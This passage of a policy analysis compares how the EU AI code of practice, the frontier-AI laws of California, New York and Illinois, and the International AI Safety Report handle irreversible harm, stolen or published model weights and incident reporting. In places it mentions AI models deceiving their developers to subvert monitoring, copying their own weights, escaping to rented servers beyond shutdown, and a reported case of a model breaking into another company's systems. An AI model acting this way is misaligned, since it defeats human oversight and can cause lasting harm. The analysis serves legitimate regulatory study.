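Suppose a signatory has trained a model that is unusually good at finding patterns in large collections of private messages. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, it would work through four steps:

1. It lists risks that the model might pose, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It takes account of published research, past incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the AI Office. This company might list the surveillance of opposition parties.
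2. It analyses the characteristics of each risk, such as its nature and its sources. "Nature" means features like speed. The sources include what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and the circumstances of its release.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. It adds four "specified" risks, whatever it concluded about the others.

Signatories must always assess these four:

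- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to get started.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort behaviour or beliefs strategically, by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

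The fourth item probably explains why OpenAI included manipulation in its compliance document a year after it removed persuasion from its main framework.

For each systemic risk, the signatory then writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and keeps monitoring after release. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. For the four specified risks it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. For any other risk it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and its estimates may be purely qualitative.

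That flexibility matters for harms that happen through politics or social change. Meta and OpenAI do not fully track a danger until someone can measure it, which is one reason their frameworks barely cover entrenchment. A signatory to the code can treat the surveillance of opposition parties as a systemic risk even without a benchmark for it.

### Reversibility as a contributing feature

In Appendix 1.2, on the nature of systemic risks, Samwald and colleagues distinguish "essential" from "contributing" characteristics. The three essential ones restate the Act's definition of systemic risk, so every systemic risk must, for example, be specific to high-impact capabilities. The six contributing characteristics are:

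- Capability-dependent: the risk grows with the model's capabilities or emerges at the frontier.
- Reach-dependent: the risk grows with the model's reach.
- High velocity: the risk "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations".
- Compounding or cascading: the risk "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions".
- Difficult or impossible to reverse: the risk, once it has materialised, leaves "persistent changes" which either "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" or are "permanently irreversible".
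- Asymmetric impact: a few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

A risk doesn't need any of these six features to be systemic, and having one of them is not enough. Irreversibility therefore counts in favour of including a risk at the third step but isn't a selection criterion, whereas it is one in OpenAI's framework. It isn't quite a severity factor either, because it affects whether a signatory covers the risk at all. Signatories have no guidance on how much weight to give it. One company could treat permanence as nearly decisive and another could note it but give it little weight, and both would have analysed the risk's nature as the measure requires.

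The advantage of this design is that it doesn't exclude harms for being slow or repairable. Meta and OpenAI combine speed and permanence in one test, which the hypothetical case of ten years of AI-assisted fraud failed. The Code lists them separately, so the fraud can be systemic without either. It might also qualify as difficult to reverse if tracing and repaying millions of households would take extraordinary effort. The nerve-agent attack is both fast and permanent. The ransomware attack is fast and could cascade, while the harm from a party that nobody can vote out is permanent but slow.

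The entry's threshold lies between those of OpenAI's criterion and Article 7 of the AI Act. Under OpenAI's criterion, a slow harm is irremediable only if no feasible measure would stop it, whereas the code also covers harm that people could put right with extraordinary effort. Article 7 covers even the wrongly refused loan, which the bank put right without extraordinary effort. The code's wording is close to Sunstein's suggestion that regulators should ask how much it would cost to go back.

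Reversibility matters less once a signatory has identified a risk. Signatories estimate the risk's probability and severity, and because the Act does not define severity, they can choose whether to count permanence. The safety margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for limits and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment, and the safeguards. These all concern how likely the company is to be wrong, but the option-value argument would also require it to consider whether it could correct the mistake. A careful company could set a wider margin for a release it can't take back, but the measure doesn't require it.

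Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where the available science doesn't allow a complete assessment. Unlike the Rio Declaration, the code ties the principle only to gaps in the data, not to irreversible damage. The stated consequence is modest, namely that signatories should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks.

### Published, stolen and altered weights

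The code treats diffusion mainly as a source of risk. In Appendix 1.3, Samwald and colleagues list sources that include "release and distribution strategies" and the model's vulnerability to leaks, theft and the removal of its safeguards. A signatory therefore considers whether publishing weights makes, say, a chemical attack more likely, but doesn't have to consider the permanent loss of control over the weights as a harm in itself.

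The entry on reversibility applies "once materialised", which can be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that gives real help with nerve agents, and a year later nobody has used it for that. On the narrow reading, no risk has materialised, so there is nothing to reverse. On the broader reading, the risk materialised when the company published the weights, because the specified risk of chemical and biological weapons includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The broader reading fits that wording better. If it is right, the spread of dangerous knowledge is already part of a risk that every signatory must assess, and that spread is hard to reverse.

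The Code of Practice is stricter about safeguards than Meta's own framework. It requires safeguards to be robust enough under attack, including attempts to train them away, and requires signatories to take the release strategy into account. Refusals that a user can remove with a short training run would be hard to defend as adequate for a dangerous open-weight model. One safeguard the Code suggests, but does not require, is to give access in stages, for example by not making the weights public "initially". This lets the company learn more about the model before deciding whether to release the weights.

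A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. Neither withdrawal nor recall can retrieve published weights, so protection against the risks of open-weight models depends almost entirely on the assessment before release. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new report to the AI Office, the chapter requires it to finish a full assessment before making the change available. One ground for a new report is a material change in the model's "affordances" (broadly, what its configuration and access allow people to do with it), and moving from closed to open release would seem to qualify. Meta promises only a timely report in that situation.

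Open-weight releases also weaken one of the code's protections. Signatories must secure their models against theft until they publish or delete the weights, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. For example, this commitment would not require a signatory to secure a model less capable than Muse Spark, whose weights Meta published in October 2026. The exemption has some logic, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But each strong open release permanently widens the exemption.

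The security standard also changed during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed signatories to at least RAND's security level 3. In the final commitment, each signatory defines its own security goal, which must cover insiders and outside non-state groups. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Planning for that attacker is a serious standard, though a state could spend far more.

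### Stolen weights as a reportable incident

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code repeats the Act's time limits, including two days for "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It also adds a category, serious cybersecurity breaches, with a limit of five days. These include cyberattacks and the removal of model weights from secure storage by a thief or by the model itself.

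The code recognizes diffusion most clearly in this reporting category. A company must report that a copy of its weights has left its control even if no one has been hurt, and it doesn't have to show that the loss is irreversible, though it almost always will be. The category also appears to cover events like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", and sends a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. An incident can therefore be resolved without the harm being repaired, as when copies of stolen weights are still circulating. It's hard to see an alternative, since requiring the harm to be undone first would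 keep such cases open forever.

The code also gives some weight to disruption that engineers repair. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The four-day water outage in the previous section might count as one, because it could have become irreversible. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but they consider them when identifying risks and when deciding whether an earlier assessment still holds.

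### Lasting power

In the first step, the company with the message-analysis model must draw on the examples of risks in Appendix 1.1. These include risks to democratic processes, privacy and freedom of expression, and risks from "concentration of power", which is not a category in any of the frameworks of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Code's sources of risk also include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

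If a government used the model to find every opposition organiser and then made itself impossible to remove, the harm would have several of the Code's contributing features. It would be very hard to reverse, a small number of people could cause it, and it might well grow with the model's capabilities. The only feature it would clearly lack is speed.

Again, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the company could drop it if a much weaker model sorted the messages nearly as well. In a statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups encouraged a strict reading of this condition. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the chairs cited estimates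 that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

That makes sense as a way to spare smaller companies, but it is less convincing as a way to sort risks, because a harm is just as irreversible if older models can already cause it. One argument for the strict reading is that a frontier developer does little to prevent such a harm by withholding its model, since the government can use an older one.

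Two of the specified risks are close to entrenchment. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to win or keep power by deceiving voters, and its definition mentions the undermining of democratic processes. Loss of control covers systems that people can no longer shut down, but not a system that fully obeys a ruler. Neither risk would cover a regime that relied on surveillance or force, so the company would have to consider it only under the general examples.

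A company that drops the risk must describe its identification process in its report to the AI Office. The Code doesn't expressly require it to justify each omission, and the company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. METR's model framework goes further, because its hypothetical developer tells the public why it left a risk out.

### From six main risks to four

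The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the draft's six main types of risk, and another law firm, A&O Shearman, reported that signatories had to base their assessment on that taxonomy. The draft also described the harms at stake very broadly. Mondaq quoted it as including effects on democratic processes, economic stability and "human agency, or society as a whole".

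| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Main types | Selected | Specified |
| Loss of control | Main type | Selected, where it may lead to large-scale threats or other systemic risks | Specified, without that condition |
| Automated AI research | Main type of its own | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
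| Persuasion and manipulation | Main type, with election interference as an example | Selected, where it causes or is likely to cause significant large-scale harm; names large-scale fraud | Specified; names democratic processes, and no longer names fraud |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main type | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Concentration of power | Not a main type | Not listed | Example to draw on |

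The final definitions of manipulation and loss of control cover harms that kill few people more easily than the third draft's did. Whether a manipulation campaign qualifies now depends on whom it targets and how, and it can qualify by distorting beliefs even if it leads to no particular decision. The definition of loss of control no longer requires a large-scale threat, so a signatory can assess the risk before it foresees any disaster.

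The Code's description of the nature of a risk also changed during drafting. The first draft covered who might drive a risk, how quickly and visibly it would materialise, and how it would develop, for instance linearly or through feedback. The EU AI Office's consultation form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked respondents which criteria make a risk systemic. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the preamble to the systemic-risk rules separated general considerations for identifying systemic risks from the "selected" risks and the "additional risks for consideration". The final list of contributing features includes speed, cascades and difficulty of reversal, but no longer includes visibility or who is behind the risk. Dropping visibility is a loss, because whether a slow harm can be put right often depends on whether anyone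 notices it.

In notes to the third draft, the drafters explained that they had shortened the list to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection, online services and digital markets, dealt with them better.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks left out fundamental rights, discrimination and privacy, even though the Act expressly includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and mentions discrimination and privacy in its preamble. The final text partly meets this objection. The third draft listed risks to fundamental rights for "potential consideration", and signatories will now draw on them when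 they compile their own lists of risks. But discrimination did not return to the mandatory list.

The company Hugging Face also criticised the selected risks. *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, repeated concerns it had raised about the risks in the first. It welcomed plans to update the code regularly, because updates would let companies concentrate on more immediate risks instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. That approach works well for harm that companies can correct after they see it, but the first clear evidence of a pandemic caused with a model's help may come too late to be of use. Hugging Face still has a point, since a company that guesses wrongly about the future will spend its effort on the wrong tests, and some harms people already suffer are permanent too.

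The drafters' argument about other laws is strongest for discrimination. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of her surname, she can rely on data protection law and, in time, on the Act's high-risk rules. The argument is weaker for entrenchment, because a government that no one can remove from office can also repeal those laws or stop enforcing them.

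## Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

The EU's code of practice lists difficulty of reversal among the features that count towards treating a risk as systemic. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have also written laws for developers of the strongest models, but these laws define the worst harm by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage. Neither "irreversible" nor "irremediable" appears in their definitions.

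Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that rewrote it, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Capitol News Illinois described it as modelled on similar bills in the other two states.

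All three laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework from 2028, and to hire independent auditors every year from then on.

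### How "irreversible" dropped out

These laws descend from SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. After the veto, Bommasani, Singer and other experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The phrase "irreversible harms" appeared in a headline about the report, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025).

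California's legislators relied on the report when they wrote SB 53. In the findings, which explain a law's purpose and impose no duties, they credit the experts with "sound principles" and cite the report as evidence that AI could pose catastrophic risk. But they did not adopt the report's word "irreversible", as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, shows. They wrote instead that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". New York's legislators kept that phrase in their findings, and the Illinois act has no findings. None of the three laws therefore states irreversibility as a reason for its rules.

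SB 53's whistleblower protections let an employee who suffers retaliation ask a court for an injunction, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rules. American courts normally ask whether the harm would otherwise be irreparable before they grant an injunction, but this section doesn't mention that test.

The word could still gain legal force through a company's own promises. A state can fine a large developer for not complying with its own published framework, so a company that promised a wider safety margin for releases it can't withdraw would have to keep that promise. It could drop the promise, however, if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which uses California's figures, contains no such promise.

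### What makes a risk catastrophic

The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in all three laws apart from small differences of layout. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm that meets these conditions:

- Size: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost.
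- Single incident: all of that harm arises from one incident.
- Cause: in the incident, a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain acts without meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks and what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

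The definition does not depend on whether the harm can be repaired. If an autonomous model spreads ransomware that destroys $5 billion of property, the attack qualifies even if every firm is working normally a month later. It is less clear whether losses that victims recover count. Suppose a model steals $1.2 billion and banks recover $1.1 billion within a week. The loss is above the threshold if a court counts everything the model took, but far below it if the court counts only what was not recovered. Legislators settled this question only for falls in the value of shares, which never count.

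The list of causes also leaves out some permanent harm. If a gang used a model to wreck a power substation that would take years to replace, and checked each step, the clause on cyberattacks would not cover the attack because the gang supervised it, however large the damage. Expert-level help with a nerve agent is covered whether or not the terrorist who gets it checks each step. The difference makes some sense, because lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle to making such weapons than to hacking, and hackers who direct an attack themselves already answer to criminal law. But it means that coverage can depend more on the cause of a disaster than on how lasting it is.

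### Harm that builds up

If five unconnected groups each used the same model's help to kill 40 people with a nerve agent, the 200 deaths would not count as one catastrophe, because no single attack killed more than 50 people.

The same question arises for financial losses. In the earlier example of AI-assisted fraud, households lost $300 billion over ten years. If an autonomous model took the money from 30 million households, the average loss would be $10,000. If each theft is a separate incident, the average loss is 100,000 times smaller than the threshold. If the whole campaign is a single incident, the total loss is 300 times the threshold. None of the laws defines "single incident", so a court or regulator would have to choose.

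The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so the incident is arguably the model's action, not the deaths that follow. On that reading, the 200 deaths would arise from a single incident if one conversation produced a recipe that a dealer sold to all five groups, but not if each group held its own conversation with the model. Regulators would then need detailed information about who talked to the model to decide which deaths to count together.

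A single incident can cause harm slowly. If someone releases a pathogen once and it kills ten people a month for six months, that one incident has caused 60 deaths. The single-incident condition therefore differs from "instantaneous" in Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks, which concerns how soon people feel the harm. The condition excludes harm that accumulates from many small causes, but not slow harm from a single incident.

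The condition probably matters little when a developer assesses a new model before release. A model that can help someone kill 40 people with a nerve agent can probably help someone kill 51, so a developer that foresaw the smaller attacks could hardly deny a material risk of a larger one.

It matters more after an attack. If a group got the recipe through an ordinary account, without stealing weights and without any loss of control, the only relevant ground for a report is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Forty deaths may not meet it. One could argue that the danger of a larger attack did materialise, on a smaller scale than feared, but a company's lawyers could fairly answer that a catastrophic risk materialises only when a catastrophe happens. The state might then receive no report of any of the five attacks under these laws, even though a report of the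 first would have been the most useful warning.

There is a good argument for some limit of this kind. If 100 million people ask a chatbot about their health each year, and one in a million dies after following reckless advice, that makes 100 deaths a year, spread across the country. The measures that prevent a chemical attack would not prevent these deaths. Without the single-incident condition, legislators would have to rely on the list of causes to exclude such cases. But the condition is blunt, because it also excludes repeated attacks of the kind the list is meant to cover.

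### When stolen weights become an incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. In California the limit is 15 days from discovering the incident, and in New York and Illinois it is 72 hours, broadly from having good grounds to believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The laws share the same four grounds:

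- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

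A developer therefore has to report the theft of a model's weights only after someone has been hurt, although a single injury is enough. Suppose a thief copies the weights in January and sells them to several buyers, and in November one buyer uses them to poison somebody. The developer has to report in November at the earliest, and only if it learns that the attacker used its model. By then nobody can recall the copies. Under the EU's code, the developer would have had five days to report the theft itself.

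The deception ground makes the rule for theft look odd. A model that deceives its developer and copies its own weights to an outside server could be reportable before anyone is hurt, but a burglar's theft of the same weights is not, even though the resulting harm could be identical. Legislators may have wanted early warning of models that resist their developers because that behaviour reveals something new about the model, while a burglary reveals only a weakness in security. For anyone trying to prevent an attack, though, the important fact in both cases is that the developer no longer controls who has the weights.

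Even the deception ground is narrow. Nobody reported an injury when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would be a critical safety incident in California only if the model had deceived OpenAI, rather than just getting past its barriers, and had demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower part of California's SB 53 contains a second, slightly wider version of the theft ground, which covers theft that results in "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as death or injury. This version does not create a duty to report. It mainly serves to identify which employees the whistleblower rules protect, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

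The laws take some account of the theft of model weights before anyone is hurt. They list "storage" among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk, and they require a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased weights. The developer must plan against theft and tell the public about its plan, but these provisions don't require it to tell the state if the plan fails.

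### Published weights and public knowledge

Publishing a model's weights counts as "deploying" it, because the term includes making a model available for modification or copying. The developer must publish the same transparency report as for a model that people can use only through a website. The laws impose no extra duty for releasing weights, even though the developer can't take them back.

The wording of the statutes does not seem to require a new report or assessment when a developer releases the weights of a previously closed model, although that step is irreversible. The reporting duty applies when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If a company ran a model on its own servers for six months and then published identical weights, the model would be neither new nor modified. The company would still have to reassess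 the model if its own framework promised a fresh assessment.

All three laws treat information differently from weights. A developer can ignore the risk from information a model provides if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the laws' term for a general-purpose model). That source could be a textbook or website, but not another company's chatbot. This avoids one weakness of Meta's uplift studies, in which each dangerous model already available makes the next look less dangerous.

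The phrase "substantially similar form" also limits the exception. Suppose the steps for making a toxin are scattered across 40 scientific papers. If a model puts them in order, explains the missing parts and corrects a beginner's mistakes, the exception should not apply, because no library has that help in a similar form.

But the exception can expand when people publish model outputs. If a user posts a dangerous recipe from a model on a website, the recipe becomes available from a source that is not a foundation model, and later models that repeat it may fall within the exception. One reason to accept this is that a developer prevents little by suppressing a recipe that anyone can look up. Still, one irreversible leak can permanently lower what the law requires of every other developer.

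### The RAISE Act before and after

New York's legislators first wrote a different version of the RAISE Act. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, and that the final agreement essentially rewrote the act on that model, with a handful of changes to strengthen it. The table compares an earlier 2025 print of the bill, from the New York State Senate, with the version the New York State Senate (2026) published for the amendment.

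| | Earlier print, 2025 | Amended act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required? | No | Yes |
| Crimes by a model that can count | Any in the penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks |
| Human involvement in those acts | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
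| Theft of weights | Reportable if it provides evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Smaller model distilled from a frontier model | Counts as a frontier model | Counts only if training exceeded 10²⁶ operations |
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Largest fine for a first breach of the main duties | $10 million | $1 million |

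The amendment broadened the definition in some cases and narrowed it in others. An attack that killed 60 people now counts as "critical harm" but would not have under the earlier print. The five attacks that killed 40 people each would have counted under the earlier print, because their total of 200 deaths exceeded its threshold and it did not require the deaths to come from a single incident.

The amendments to New York's act narrowed the duty to report the spread of model weights. The sponsors had wanted companies to tell the state about serious incidents, including the theft of a dangerous model, according to a summary from the New York State Senate. The bill that passed in June 2025 kept the wording on stolen weights and also covered "inadvertent release", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Under that bill, a company would have had to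 file a report within 72 hours if an employee uploaded the weights to a public site by mistake. Under the amended act, the company may not have to report such a mistake even after somebody is hurt, because it is doubtful that downloading a file from a public page counts as "unauthorized access".

The clause on distillation matters for the same reason. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it similar abilities at much lower cost. The earlier print treated the small model as a frontier model too, though only large developers had duties. The amended act defines frontier models by computing power, so it doesn't cover a distilled model trained with 10²⁵ operations, however dangerous its abilities. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more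 legislation.

New York's regulators may still be able to require developers to report stolen model weights. The amended act creates an office within the state's department of financial services and allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. A developer might object, however, that legislators considered such a rule and dropped it.

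### Elections, institutions and loss of control

None of the three definitions directly covers entrenchment. The ruling party that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to vote out does not kill or injure more than 50 people, destroy $1 billion of property or, on the facts given, do any of the listed things. The list also omits voter manipulation, since "theft by false pretense" covers a model that tricks people out of their savings but not one that deceives voters. The earlier RAISE print had a longer list of crimes, but it also required 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it would have excluded the same cases.

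The laws also exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". States have an obvious reason for this, since trying to police federal agencies would invite a lawsuit they would probably lose. But the exclusion leaves a gap in the definition of catastrophe, because a federal government that had removed the checks on its own power would also have a large say in what was lawful. The exclusion doesn't cover foreign or state governments, but their conduct would still have to cause the casualties or losses the laws specify.

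The statutes do not distinguish a loss of control that nobody can reverse from a trivial one. If a model escaped to servers it rented with money it had earned, and nobody could shut it down, this would be close to a permanent loss of control. But if the model had harmed no one so far, the escape would not be reportable as "loss of control", which requires death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report it only if the model had escaped by deception and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The injury requirement makes sense for ordinary malfunctions, because developers often lose control of models in trivial ways.

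A large developer must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and its framework must cover models that circumvent oversight. Officials could therefore learn that a model was getting better at evading control before it had hurt anyone. These requirements are the closest the three laws come to monitoring for irreversible loss.

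New York and Illinois also require large developers to file statements identifying their owners, including anyone with 5% or more of a privately held company. These statements may help officials notice a change of ownership, but the laws attach no consequence to concentrated ownership.

### Certainty, enforcement and the critics

Hochul's main complaint about the original bill was that it was vague. She wrote in her signing memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Numerical thresholds address that complaint better than the word "irreversible" would. The European Commission needed a list of examples to explain when damage to infrastructure is irreversible, and even with those examples, a repaired bridge might qualify while a three-month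 stoppage might not. A death count leaves less room for dispute in court, which matters when a state attorney general has to prove a violation.

Uniform wording was another aim. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce "patchwork policy" and give companies clearer expectations. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, also spoke of "clear expectations", and of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks*. But New York and Illinois also copied the gaps in California's definitions.

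Legislators probably included some of the limits to avoid constitutional challenges. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that restricting New York's law to models developed, deployed or operating in the state may help it withstand legal challenges, although the earlier print of the bill already had this restriction. The exception for public information may serve a similar purpose, since a law that held companies responsible for repeating such information would be easier to attack as a restriction on speech. But constitutional concerns don't explain why the casualty threshold must be met in a single incident, or why theft requires a victim.

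Critics saw the influence of industry. City & State wrote that SB 53 itself had become law only after significant changes "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". An analysis for the California State Assembly recorded that TechNet and other industry groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, though it noted that some groups might not yet have caught up with the latest amendments. Lobbying doesn't make a definition wrong, however, and companies would be unlikely to ask for lower casualty figures.

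The better criticism is that the laws provide less certainty than their exact thresholds suggest. A developer still has to decide whether a risk of crossing them is "foreseeable and material", and two careful companies could disagree about that for the same model. Depending on how "single incident" is read, the size of the fraud in the example can change by a factor of 30 million. The missing rule on theft would also have been easy to make precise. The 2025 wording depended on "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which is vague, but requiring developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights would be clearer than the rule the three states adopted. Companies might fear embarrassment or copycat attacks, but incident reports are already exempt from the states' public-records laws.

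Correcting the definition of "catastrophic risk" later may be slow. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and covered developers, but it doesn't have to consider the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's office and the Illinois agency can recommend any change to their states' laws, but their first reports are due in 2028 and by the start of 2029, respectively.

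### Federal pressure on the state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national approach, according to Mondaq. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision, so the order does not do so by itself. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation.

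Federal rules could replace some or all of the requirements in these state laws. California's act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and regulators in California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that compliance with federal rules could satisfy the whole Illinois act, but those rules would also have to require equivalent independent audits.

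Whether a federal rule would cover diffusion better depends on what developers must report. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from the office of Representative Moran of Texas, would require them to report certain capabilities as well as injuries. The capabilities include those that could help people obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons they could not otherwise make, and advances in automated AI development that could greatly shorten the time to more capable systems. Developers would have to report such capabilities before anyone was hurt, when a report about an irreversible harm is most useful.

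## The International AI Safety Report and intergovernmental texts

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois defined catastrophe without the word "irreversible", but scientists who advise governments use the idea more freely. Their main joint publication is the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), reviews evidence that appeared before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

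The International AI Safety Report and intergovernmental texts apply the idea of irreversibility most directly to the release of model weights, which they call irreversible, and to loss of control, which they define partly by how hard it would be to regain control. When they discuss jobs and human autonomy, they write about how long the effects last.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Bengio and colleagues state that "open-weight model releases are irreversible". The claim follows from how copying works, so it needs no experimental support. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to determined ones.

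Taking a model down is therefore partly effective, and probably more so the sooner it happens. If 300 people have downloaded a model, removing it may keep it from nearly everyone who would have misused it. After 300,000 downloads, removal achieves much less. In Sunstein's terms, reversing the release quickly becomes harder until no one can do it.

An irreversible model release doesn't necessarily cause irremediable harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend thinking of safeguards in layers, some of them outside the model, such as controls on the reagents that an attacker needs for a biological weapon. If a model that gives real help with a pathogen is already circulating, a government can still feasibly stop the damage by making the materials harder to buy, though this costs money and someone has to maintain the controls for as long as copies of the model exist.

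However, the developer can do little, because it can't make anyone install an update. Companies that build products on the model inherit its flaws. The damage can also reach other developers, because attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Researchers can mark published weights to make copies easier to trace, but the copies still can't be recalled.

The evidence on misuse is more mixed than the evidence on recall. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people can train away a downloaded model's refusals. Some have tried to prevent this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by making models resist harmful retraining. Bengio and colleagues say robust resistance has been difficult to achieve so far, and they list how useful such techniques are in the real world among the main gaps in the evidence. These techniques matter more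 for open-weight models than for closed ones because the developer has to build them in before release.

They also set out seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders can't use at all to one whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. A company can move back down through the first four levels, even after letting customers retrain the model on its servers. It can't move back once it reaches the fifth level, where people can download the weights. A licence that restricts use lets the company sue people who break its terms, but the company can't take back the copies they have downloaded.

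Like the Frontier Model Forum, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. They also find no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. This gap matters most for open-weight models.

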